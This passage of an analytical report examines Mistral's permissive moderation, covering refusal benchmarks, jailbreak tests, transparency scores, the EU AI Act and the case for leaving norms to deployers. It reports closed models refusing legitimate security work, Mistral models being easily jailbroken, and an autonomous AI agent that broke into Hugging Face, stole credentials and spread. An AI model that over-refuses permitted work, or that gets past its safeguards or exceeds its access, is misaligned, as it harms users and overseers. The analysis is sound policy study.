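A model that rarely refuses could therefore still have good judgement. The best available check on Large 3 is XSTest, on which it scored 0.94. More than half of XSTest's questions are harmless, so a model that often refused those couldn't score so high. GLM 5.1 scored 0.46 and Gemini 0.75. But Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, two of the most cautious models, also scored 0.94 while refusing more than twice as many AIR-Bench requests as Large 3. On this evidence, Mistral's permissiveness gave it no advantage in avoiding over-refusal. However, XSTest's questions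 are short and have been public since 2023, and professional users ask more demanding ones.

In computer security the advantage is real. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* gives the October preview's results on the three tests in the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index:

| Model | CWE-Bench-AA | DeepsecBench-AA | CyberGym-E2E-AA | Average (Cyber Index) |
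|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4, preview | 51% | 16% | 82% | 50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 57% | 24% | 78% | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 37% | 0% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 27% | 1% | 29 |

Astra and Opus did better than Large 4 on the first two tests but scored almost nothing on the third, where they declined some tasks. In that test, a model reproduces a real flaw in open-source software and then repairs it. According to Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*, Mistral attributes the low scores to closed models' safety filters, which it says block attempts to prove that a flaw exists, often the first step in defence. ITPro attributed the near-zero scores to Cybench, a set of competition exercises, but the table shows that they come from CyberGym.

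The result supports Mistral's complaint about those two models, but GPT-6 Luna is also closed and scored 78%, so a company can host a model and still let it do this work. The index also counts every refusal as a failure. That helps defenders choose a tool, but it doesn't measure how many attackers the same refusals would have stopped.

Mistral also sells to armed forces, another group that cautious models might be expected to hinder. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 20 models on questions about military law and rules of engagement. Outright refusals were rare, so a permissive model had little to gain. The model that refused most, Qwen 3 Next 80B, declined 9 questions, or 1.7%. Mistral Small 24B answered 91.8% correctly and came 14th, behind three of Anthropic's small Claude models.

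### Bare models and filtered systems

None of these tests covered Mistral's optional safety controls. Enkrypt AI, the independent researcher, the Future of Life Institute, and Vij and colleagues all report results under a model's name and mention no moderation classifier. Their figures therefore show roughly how the models behave when a developer adds no guardrails.

"Mistral Large" can mean a file of weights, that model on Mistral's servers, or a product with a filter in front of it, so people often confuse them. MLCommons avoided this by calling the system it graded *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation*, but few testers include the filter in the name.

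Comparisons with closed models add to the confusion. Anthropic, for instance, runs classifiers around some of its models that customers can't remove. When a tester sends the same prompt to Claude and Mistral Large 3, a refusal by Claude may come from the weights or from a classifier, while a refusal by Mistral's model usually comes from the weights alone. This is a reasonable way to compare the two services as sold, but it doesn't show which company trained its model to refuse more.

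The company hosting a model may also affect its test results. Enkrypt AI used Amazon's cloud for Pixtral Large and Mistral's platform for Pixtral 12B, so different companies' checks could have applied to each. AVID (2026), a public database of AI flaws, records that Mistral Small 24B passed all 256 trials testing whether it would complete a partial ethnic slur. The entry lists Together AI, another hosting company, as the deployer. This result covers one narrow behaviour on one company's machines, and a self-hosted copy might behave differently. Artificial Analysis tested the Large 4 preview while only Mistral could host it, so nobody outside the company knows what filters were running.

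There is little evidence about the filtered products. The researcher who ran the 30-prompt test also tried the jailbreak on Mistral's chat assistant and got harmful answers, sometimes after another attempt or two. This check was informal and the results weren't counted, but it suggests that the assistant's system prompt and moderation didn't reliably make up for the model's weakness.

### Stanford's transparency index

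Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers in December 2025 on what they tell the public, using 100 yes-or-no questions. Mistral got 18 points, down from 55 the year before (Stanford, 2025). The average was about 40. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each.

The 37-point fall overstates the decline in Mistral's disclosure. The researchers changed the questions in 2025, making several of them harder, and the average score dropped by 17 points. Mistral prepared its own report for the 2024 edition, which gave it a chance to supply missing information. It didn't prepare one in 2025, so the researchers searched its public pages with help from an AI agent. They also scored Mistral Medium 3, whose weights Mistral hasn't released. An open model would have earned at least the point for open weights.

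The pattern of the points is more telling than the total:

| Subject | Score |
|---|---|
| List of risks considered during development | 0 |
| Evaluation of the model's risks | 0 |
| Outside evaluation before release | 0 |
| Mitigations added in post-training, and their effect | 0 |
| Behaviours the model is permitted or forbidden | 0 |
| Default system prompt | 0 |
| Safety tools offered to developers | 1 |
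| Guidance on responsible use | 1 |
| Uses that customers may not make of the model | 1 |
| How Mistral enforces those rules | 1 |

Mistral scored points for the controls that others can add and the rules that others must follow, but none for what it had done to the model itself. A deployer reading Mistral's disclosures would learn which filters they could buy, but not how the model would behave without them, which they would need to know to decide whether to buy one.

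Stanford CRFM awards points in the index for disclosure, regardless of what is disclosed. It gave Mistral three points for making clear that it had no bug bounty, no procedure for reporting flaws in its models and no legal protection for researchers. For each of these points, CRFM cited the clause in Mistral's terms that forbids vulnerability testing. For the point on developers' safety tools, it cited the safety prompt's flag under its old name, safe_mode, which Mistral had corrected almost two years earlier.

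Mistral could easily have avoided some of the zeros by openly describing a policy of light moderation. A developer earns the point for permitted behaviours if it states that it places no restrictions on its model, and two of the points on mitigations if it states that it doesn't reduce risk in post-training. Röttger had asked for that kind of openness in 2023.

### What Mistral has disclosed since

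With Large 4 in October 2026, Mistral published a refusal rate and a short description of its red-teaming. Stanford CRFM had found neither for Medium 3 when it compiled its index, but these disclosures probably wouldn't change many of the scores. To earn the point for risk evaluation, a developer must publish figures for most of the risks it says it considered, and Mistral's figure covers only cyber requests. For outside evaluation, Stanford CRFM asks for the evaluators' names, the terms of their work and any payments, which Mistral hasn't disclosed for Large 4. Mistral says the model has "built-in guardrails" but doesn't describe them.

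Mistral also keeps its training data closed. NVIDIA's model card for the March 2026 release, *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B*, lists the collection of the model's training data as "Undisclosed". Small 4 is one of the models that refused almost every plain request in the 30-prompt test, and Mistral hasn't explained what it changed to make the model refuse them.

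## The case for leaving norms to deployers

Mistral makes four claims in support of light moderation, spread across its 2023 founding post, its usage policy, its launch text for Large 4 and the public remarks of its chief executive, Arthur Mensch. The first is that a few American companies shouldn't decide what is acceptable for everyone, because that varies between products and cultures. The second is that deployers know their own setting and can take responsibility for it. The third is that refusals imposed by a provider do harm of their own. The fourth is that Europe needs models that no foreign company or government can take away.

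These claims have to justify releasing models that comply with most requests and offering restrictions as optional extras. Publishing weights is a separate choice, since a model can refuse many requests or few whether or not its weights are public. Some of Mistral's reasons justify open weights much better than they justify models that rarely refuse.

### Whose standards a model should follow

In its founding post, Mistral AI called closed services a "cultural liability" because the provider fully controls what the model generates and leaves customers little room to change it. Developers who have a model's weights don't have to depend on the provider's "choices and biases". Mensch made a similar point about countries in a 2024 interview with The New York Times, saying that French and American values differ in subtle but important ways.

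Mistral AI later put the idea into its usage policy as two principles. One is that technology should be as neutral as possible. The other is to limit abuse while trusting users to "define and use available and robust controls adapted to you and your priorities".

Standards vary by country and by user. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in France but legal in the United States. A crime novelist, a hospital pharmacist and a ten-year-old need different answers to a question about poisons, and no single set of trained refusals will suit all three.

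But a model that usually complies isn't neutral either. If someone asks for an essay denying the Holocaust, the model can write it, decline, or explain why the claim is false. Writing it fits American law better than French law. Mistral's policy for its own services follows the French approach and forbids such content, so the company doesn't leave the question for every user to settle alone.

Mistral could answer that a permissive default is easier to change than a restrictive one. A deployer can add a system prompt or a guardrail in an afternoon. Removing a trained refusal is much harder, and customers of a closed service may not be able to do it at all. A developer that can't predict what its customers will need therefore leaves them more options by refusing less. This is a good argument where customers legitimately disagree, as they do about swearing, erotic fiction or political satire.

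It has limits even there, because a guardrail can only block a suicidal person's message, while a well-trained model can answer it kindly.

The argument also doesn't cover requests that almost every deployer would want refused. Schools, banks and newspapers in any country have no use for sexual material about children, and Mistral bans it wherever its policy applies. Yet in Enkrypt AI's tests, two Mistral models gave harmful answers to more than half of the prompts on that subject. A likely explanation is that Mistral hadn't trained the models well enough to resist those prompts, and respect for cultural differences can't explain the result.

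Companies outside America are cautious too. The Future of Life Institute's comparison included models from three Chinese developers, and each refused at least 77% of the AIR-Bench requests, compared with 40% for Mistral Large 3. Those developers have their own political restrictions, which European customers may like even less than American ones. But they evidently didn't think they had to refuse as little as Mistral does to serve customers in many countries.

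### Whether deployers can take responsibility

In July 2026, after the Future of Life Institute ranked it last of nine companies, Mistral told the news agency AFP that the ranking penalised open-weight models. Mistral argued that companies using such models decide how to calibrate and deploy them, and can build the safety controls their own context requires, according to La Gazette France's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*.

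Leaving norms to deployers makes sense for many of Mistral's customers. A bank knows who its own customers are, employs people to keep it within the law, and answers to a regulator. Mistral knows much less about the bank's customers, and a rule it wrote for every deployer would probably fit the bank badly.

This argument is weaker as a defence of Mistral's ranking. La Gazette France pointed out that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai also publish many open-weight models, and all three placed above Mistral. The institute's method may well favour closed models, but that doesn't explain why Mistral came behind other companies that release weights.

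The argument also assumes that deployers will act, but people often keep the setting they start with. In a 2001 study of an American company's pension plan, the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that far more new employees saved when the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out. Software developers differ because configuring a product is part of their job and a careless choice can embarrass their employer. Still, a developer who never reads the moderation pages gets Mistral's API without guardrails. Mistral could show how much this matters by publishing the share of API requests that carry a guardrail.

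Some deployers intend harm, and optional controls won't stop them. Someone who downloads a model to write phishing emails won't install Shieldstral to block those emails, so any protection has to come from the model's training or from limits on who can get the model.

Mistral's defenders can reply that trained refusals don't stop such people for long either, since they can download a copy that somebody else has retrained. On this view, stronger refusals would inconvenience honest users and barely slow down criminals. This is a serious point about people who can choose their own weights, but it doesn't apply to the many people who use a Mistral model through an app or a hosted service and can't replace the weights. For them, a trained refusal may be the only thing that stops the model from answering a harmful request.

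Even an honest deployer may choose too little protection, because much of the harm falls on other people. Suppose a filter costs the deployer *c* a year in engineering, delays and false alarms, and prevents an incident that would otherwise happen with probability *p*. The incident would cost the deployer *D* and outsiders *T*. A deployer who considers only its own budget will add the filter if

$$pD > c$$

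but the filter is worth having for everyone together if

$$p(D + T) > c$$

In an invented example, a filter costs €10,000 and prevents an incident that has a 1% chance of happening. The incident would cost the deployer €200,000 and other people €5 million. The filter saves the deployer an expected €2,000, which is less than its price, so it looks like a waste of money to the deployer. Including other people's losses, the expected saving is €52,000. The people who would bear most of the loss, such as the targets of a scam, didn't choose the model or its settings.

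Courts can narrow this gap by making deployers pay for the harm they cause others. That works if the victim can trace the harm to a deployer who has the money to pay. It works fairly well when the deployer is a bank, but hardly at all when the deployer is an anonymous person with a rented server.

A deployer also needs to know what it is taking responsibility for. Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, called Mistral's use of the term open source "open-washing" and argued that withholding the training data of its Mistral 3 models made proper evaluation and compliance testing impossible. "Impossible" goes too far, since outsiders have learned a good deal about these models by prompting them. But each deployer has to repeat that work, and small ones probably won't. Mistral would strengthen its own argument by telling deployers what it had trained each model to refuse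 and how often the training failed.

### What refusals cost defenders

Mistral AI argued in its launch text for Large 4 that "provider-level refusals can block legitimate vulnerability research and incident response". It added that losing access to a model during an incident can itself become a security risk. Large 4 instead lets organisations do advanced security work under their own policies.

The main evidence for leaving norms to deployers is the CyberGym test, on which Mistral's Large 4 preview scored 82%, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored almost nothing because they declined tasks. The scores come from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm whose full results are less favorable to Large 4.

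In *Independent tests rank Mistral's new trillion-parameter Large 4...*, Tom's Hardware lists Cyber Index results for seven models. On one of the index's three tests, the five models that did the tasks all scored between 74% and 82%, including two closed American models, xAI's Grok 4.7 at 74% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at 78%. Large 4 came last of the seven on the other two tests.

The index is an average of the three tests, so it is possible to estimate what the refusals cost. If Astra had matched Luna's 78% on CyberGym, its index score would have been

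$$\frac{63 + 37 + 78}{3} \approx 59$$

instead of 33, which would have put it first. Astra's low score is therefore almost certainly a result of its refusals, as Mistral says. The same calculation suggests that Large 4 beat Astra by being willing to do the work, since Astra did better on both tests that it attempted. A defender who needs a willing model can also find one elsewhere. Xiaomi's open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 79% on CyberGym and 56 on the whole index, against 50 for Large 4.

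A break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that guardrails can block legitimate work outside a benchmark too. An autonomous AI agent got into part of the company's systems through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the agent's actions. They first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands.

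The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai (Zhipu AI), on their own machines. It helped them reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days, without sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company. Hugging Face recommended that defenders choose and test a model they can host themselves before they need it. It also said the case was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

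Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's co-founder, went further in a post quoted by CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent shows cost*, writing that all defenders need more powerful models "without restrictions, especially open ones". The incident supports his call for open models better than his call for unrestricted ones. A provider's guardrails had blocked the work, and moving to a self-hosted model, GLM-5.2, removed them. Hugging Face didn't mention having to weaken GLM-5.2's own refusals, so a model with trained refusals may have been good enough.

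The obvious objection is that attackers gain the same ability, since reproducing a flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it. Asking users about their purpose doesn't help much, because attackers lie. CNA reported that attackers in recent breaches had persuaded models that their work was legitimate and defensive, which made AI companies wary of relaxing their safeguards.

Mistral co-founder Guillaume Lample argues that malicious actors already get past the protections on closed models, so companies and governments need capable models to defend themselves, according to Alliancy's *Avec Mistral Large 4, Mistral AI mise sur l'open weight*. If refusals stop honest defenders and not attackers, they do more harm than good. But getting past a closed model's protections takes effort and leaves a record with the provider, who can close the account, while an attacker who runs Large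 4 privately leaves no such record.

Mistral also replies that comparable models are already available, and its own figures support this. In the chart Mistral published with Large 4's weights, the final version scores 51% on the Cyber Index, behind two open Chinese models, MiMo (56%) and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (57%). An attacker who couldn't get Large 4 could use either of those.

Every developer can give this reply, so each release makes the next one look harmless, and nobody is responsible for their combined effect. The reply also conflicts with how Mistral advertises Large 4, as the best model in the world at reproducing and patching real flaws. Mistral can't tell defenders that this ability matters while telling critics that it makes no difference to attackers. The three-point lead over MiMo suggests that the release gave defenders and attackers only a little more than they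 already had.

In practice, Mistral makes this decision itself. It trained Large 4 to refuse malicious cyber requests and offers the security variant only to partners under contract. According to Le Café du Geek, Orange Cyberdefense will use that variant with access controls, logging and human supervision, and experts will make the critical decisions.

OpenAI has a similar scheme, a trusted access programme that gives approved defenders more help from its models. It admitted Hugging Face days after the break-in there became public. An analyst at the investment bank Baird told CNA that American companies should move from one refusal policy for everyone towards this kind of controlled access. Controlled access would reduce the harm that refusals do without leaving the rules to whoever has the model, but a company that hasn't applied before an attack may get access too late.

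### Models that nobody can switch off

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. The letter barred Anthropic from giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models without a licence. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, called this extension unprecedented.

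Anthropic took both models offline the same day, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). It could not tell which users were foreign, so it shut everyone out, Journal du Net's *L'Europe s'inquiète après la désactivation de Mythos 5 et Fable 5* reported. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). A European company that had built its security work around Fable 5 would have been without it for 18 days, with no notice and nobody in Europe to appeal to.

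Four months later, Mistral drew on this fear when it launched Large 4. Alliancy quotes the company as saying that companies and states shouldn't have to depend on a closed-model supplier that could arbitrarily disable their cyber defences. The June episode shows that the danger is real, although in that case the supplier's government forced the shutdown.

A company that had downloaded an open-weight model would have been safe from such an order, however often the model refused requests. Mistral could train every future model to refuse as much as Claude does and still offer the same protection against a foreign government.

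Deployers in Europe might object to an American company's rules about what a model may answer, and access to the model's weights lets them change those rules. That supports the right to modify a model, but it doesn't determine what the model should do before anyone has modified it.

The American government's stated reason for acting also supports the opposing argument. Journal du Net reported that the government acted after learning of a way around some of Fable 5's guardrails. Governments that see weak safeguards as a security threat may therefore be quicker to intervene. They can't recall weights already downloaded, but they could stop a company from publishing the next set.

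Customers who use Mistral's hosted models have less protection than those who download the weights, because Mistral can withdraw hosted models in the EU's systemic-risk category. In its 2025 terms, Mistral promises reasonable notice and a reasonable effort to supply an alternative, but it can skip the notice if an authority demands faster action. That authority would at least be European for a French customer, but a Brazilian company that moved from Anthropic's service to Mistral's would still depend on a provider in a foreign jurisdiction.

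European researchers disagreed about what to do after the June shutdown. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin called for Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger, who had compiled the 178 questions for Mistral 7B, thought Europe couldn't compete with models like Mythos. He proposed securing access through contracts tied to data centre investments and backed by credible trade threats.

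Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen wanted several European suppliers and warned against counting on companies to keep publishing weights. His warning also applies to Mistral, which has kept some models' weights private. Customers can keep the models they have downloaded, but they have no guarantee that Mistral will publish the next model's weights.

The sovereignty argument is also good for Mistral's business. After the shutdown, Jordan Bardella, the leader of France's National Rally, called for faster support for Mistral, and Bruno Retailleau of the Republicans wanted to direct public purchasing towards sovereign suppliers. Light moderation may also save the company money, because careful refusal training is expensive and over-refusal annoys paying customers.

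Mensch has used this kind of argument against rivals. When executives of American AI companies warned in September 2026 that AI could threaten humanity's existence, he dismissed the warnings as self-serving, according to Cybernews. Self-interest is an equally good reason to check both sides' claims carefully. The claim about withdrawal holds up, because the Commerce Department did issue its order, but it isn't a reason to choose Mistral over other publishers of weights. Hugging Face, an American company with French founders, used a Chinese developer's model for its emergency, and Mistral itself now resells that developer's models.

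### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places legal duties on both the companies that make models and those that use them. Its terms differ from the ones used so far. A "provider" is a company that develops a model or an AI product and puts it on the market, and a "deployer" is whoever uses an AI system in their work. A company that builds a chatbot on Large 4 and sells it to shops is therefore the chatbot's provider, and the shops are its deployers.

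| Who | Role under the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content |
| Mistral, if the model poses a systemic risk | Provider of a systemic-risk model | Also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure |
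| A company that sells a chatbot built on the model | Provider of an AI system | Make sure people know they are talking to a machine, with much stricter duties for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| A shop or employer that uses the chatbot | Deployer | Few duties for ordinary uses, but human oversight and monitoring for high-risk ones |
| A person using the model privately | None | None under the Act |

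Much of this fits Mistral's argument. The strictest product rules depend on how a product is used, which the model's developer often can't foresee. The Act's rules for general-purpose models also don't list requests that a model must refuse. A novelist's tool and a children's tutor can follow different norms, as long as both comply with other laws.

Mistral's contract follows the same division. Under it, Mistral is the provider of its own models but not of anything a customer builds with them. Mistral also states in the contract that it supplies no high-risk systems. If a customer needs more information about a model to meet its own legal duties, Mistral must normally supply it within 14 days, although it can withhold trade secrets.

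Another clause is harder to reconcile with the idea that deployers take responsibility. Customers must tell Mistral about serious incidents with systemic-risk models, but they may not report an incident with any Mistral product to the authorities unless the law requires it. Mistral has its own duty to report, which is an argument for a single channel. But a customer who thinks Mistral has played down an incident would break the contract by volunteering the details to a regulator.

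The Act supports the argument less when the deployer is a private person or a criminal. Private users have no duties under it. Someone who retrains a model to stop it refusing usually doesn't take on the developer's duties either. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, those duties normally apply only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model, and removing refusals takes far less. Criminal law still covers what such people do with the model, but it generally applies after the harm.

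For the most powerful models, the Act doesn't let the developer pass all responsibility on. It presumes a systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Mistral's documents don't state how it classifies Large 4, news.at found, but a rough estimate is possible. Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell processors for about two months. That comes to

$$3{,}800 \times 60 \times 86{,}400 \approx 2 \times 10^{10}$$

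processor-seconds. To pass the threshold, each processor would have had to average about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly a fifth of the speed Nvidia quotes for these chips at the 16-bit precision common in training. Large training runs often manage more than that. But Large 4 uses only a small part of its network for each piece of text, and models of this kind tend to make less efficient use of their processors. Large 4 is therefore close to the threshold and may well be over it.

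The answer affects how useful the Act's open-source exemption is. The exemption frees developers from most of the documentation duties in the first row of the table, though not from the copyright policy or the training summary. It doesn't cover systemic-risk models, and it requires a free and open-source licence that lets people use, change and distribute the model. Large 4's licence restricts offering the model as a service, so the model probably wouldn't qualify even if it fell below the threshold. The Apache 2.0 licences of Large 3 and Small 4 fit the licence requirement much better.

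### What Mistral lobbied for, signed and published

In November 2023, as negotiations on the Act neared their end, Mensch argued publicly that it should regulate applications, not the underlying models. Under that approach, the law would have left norms to deployers. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was advising Mistral, also campaigned against strict rules for models. France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of such models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The final Act kept binding rules for models, with the open-source exemption.

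In July 2025, Mensch joined the heads of more than 40 other European companies in asking the EU to delay the AI Act's main obligations by two years. The same month, Mistral agreed to sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign it. Mistral could seek a delay and still prepare to comply, and it told AFP in July 2026 that it complied with the Act.

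The code's chapter on safety applies only to systemic-risk models. It names four risks that developers must always consider: loss of human control over AI, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Hate speech and medical advice aren't on that list. Signatories therefore keep much of their freedom over contested content, but can't leave the four listed risks for their customers to manage. Their safeguards must also withstand attempts to remove or bypass them, such as jailbreaking and retraining, taking into account how the model is released.

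That last requirement is awkward for Mistral. In the few outside tests of its recent models, they refused most direct harmful requests but were easy to jailbreak. Because Mistral publishes the weights, other people can also retrain the models. If Large 4 is a systemic-risk model, Mistral has to show that the danger remaining after people tamper with the model is acceptable. Its tests with reduced moderation may have produced some of that evidence, but Mistral has published little of it.

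Mistral had made a more general promise in May 2024, when it was one of 16 companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories agreed to define the level at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, to explain how they would stay below it, and not to develop or deploy the model if they couldn't. By signing, Mistral accepted that a developer should withhold some models even if its customers want them.

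The companies were to publish their frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral hadn't published one by 3 June 2026, almost 16 months after that deadline. The Code of Practice requires developers of systemic-risk models to give a safety framework to the EU's AI Office, but they have to publish a summary only where that is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Regulators could therefore have read a framework that Mistral's customers haven't seen.

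The trust principle in Mistral's usage policy also commits the company to transparency about its models, policies and enforcement. With the Large 4 preview, Mistral promised more details about its post-training methods. A full account of how the model learned to refuse would help deployers far more than a general assurance that they are in control.

Since 2 August 2026, the Act has allowed the Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Large 4 came out in October 2026, so the rules have applied to it since its release.
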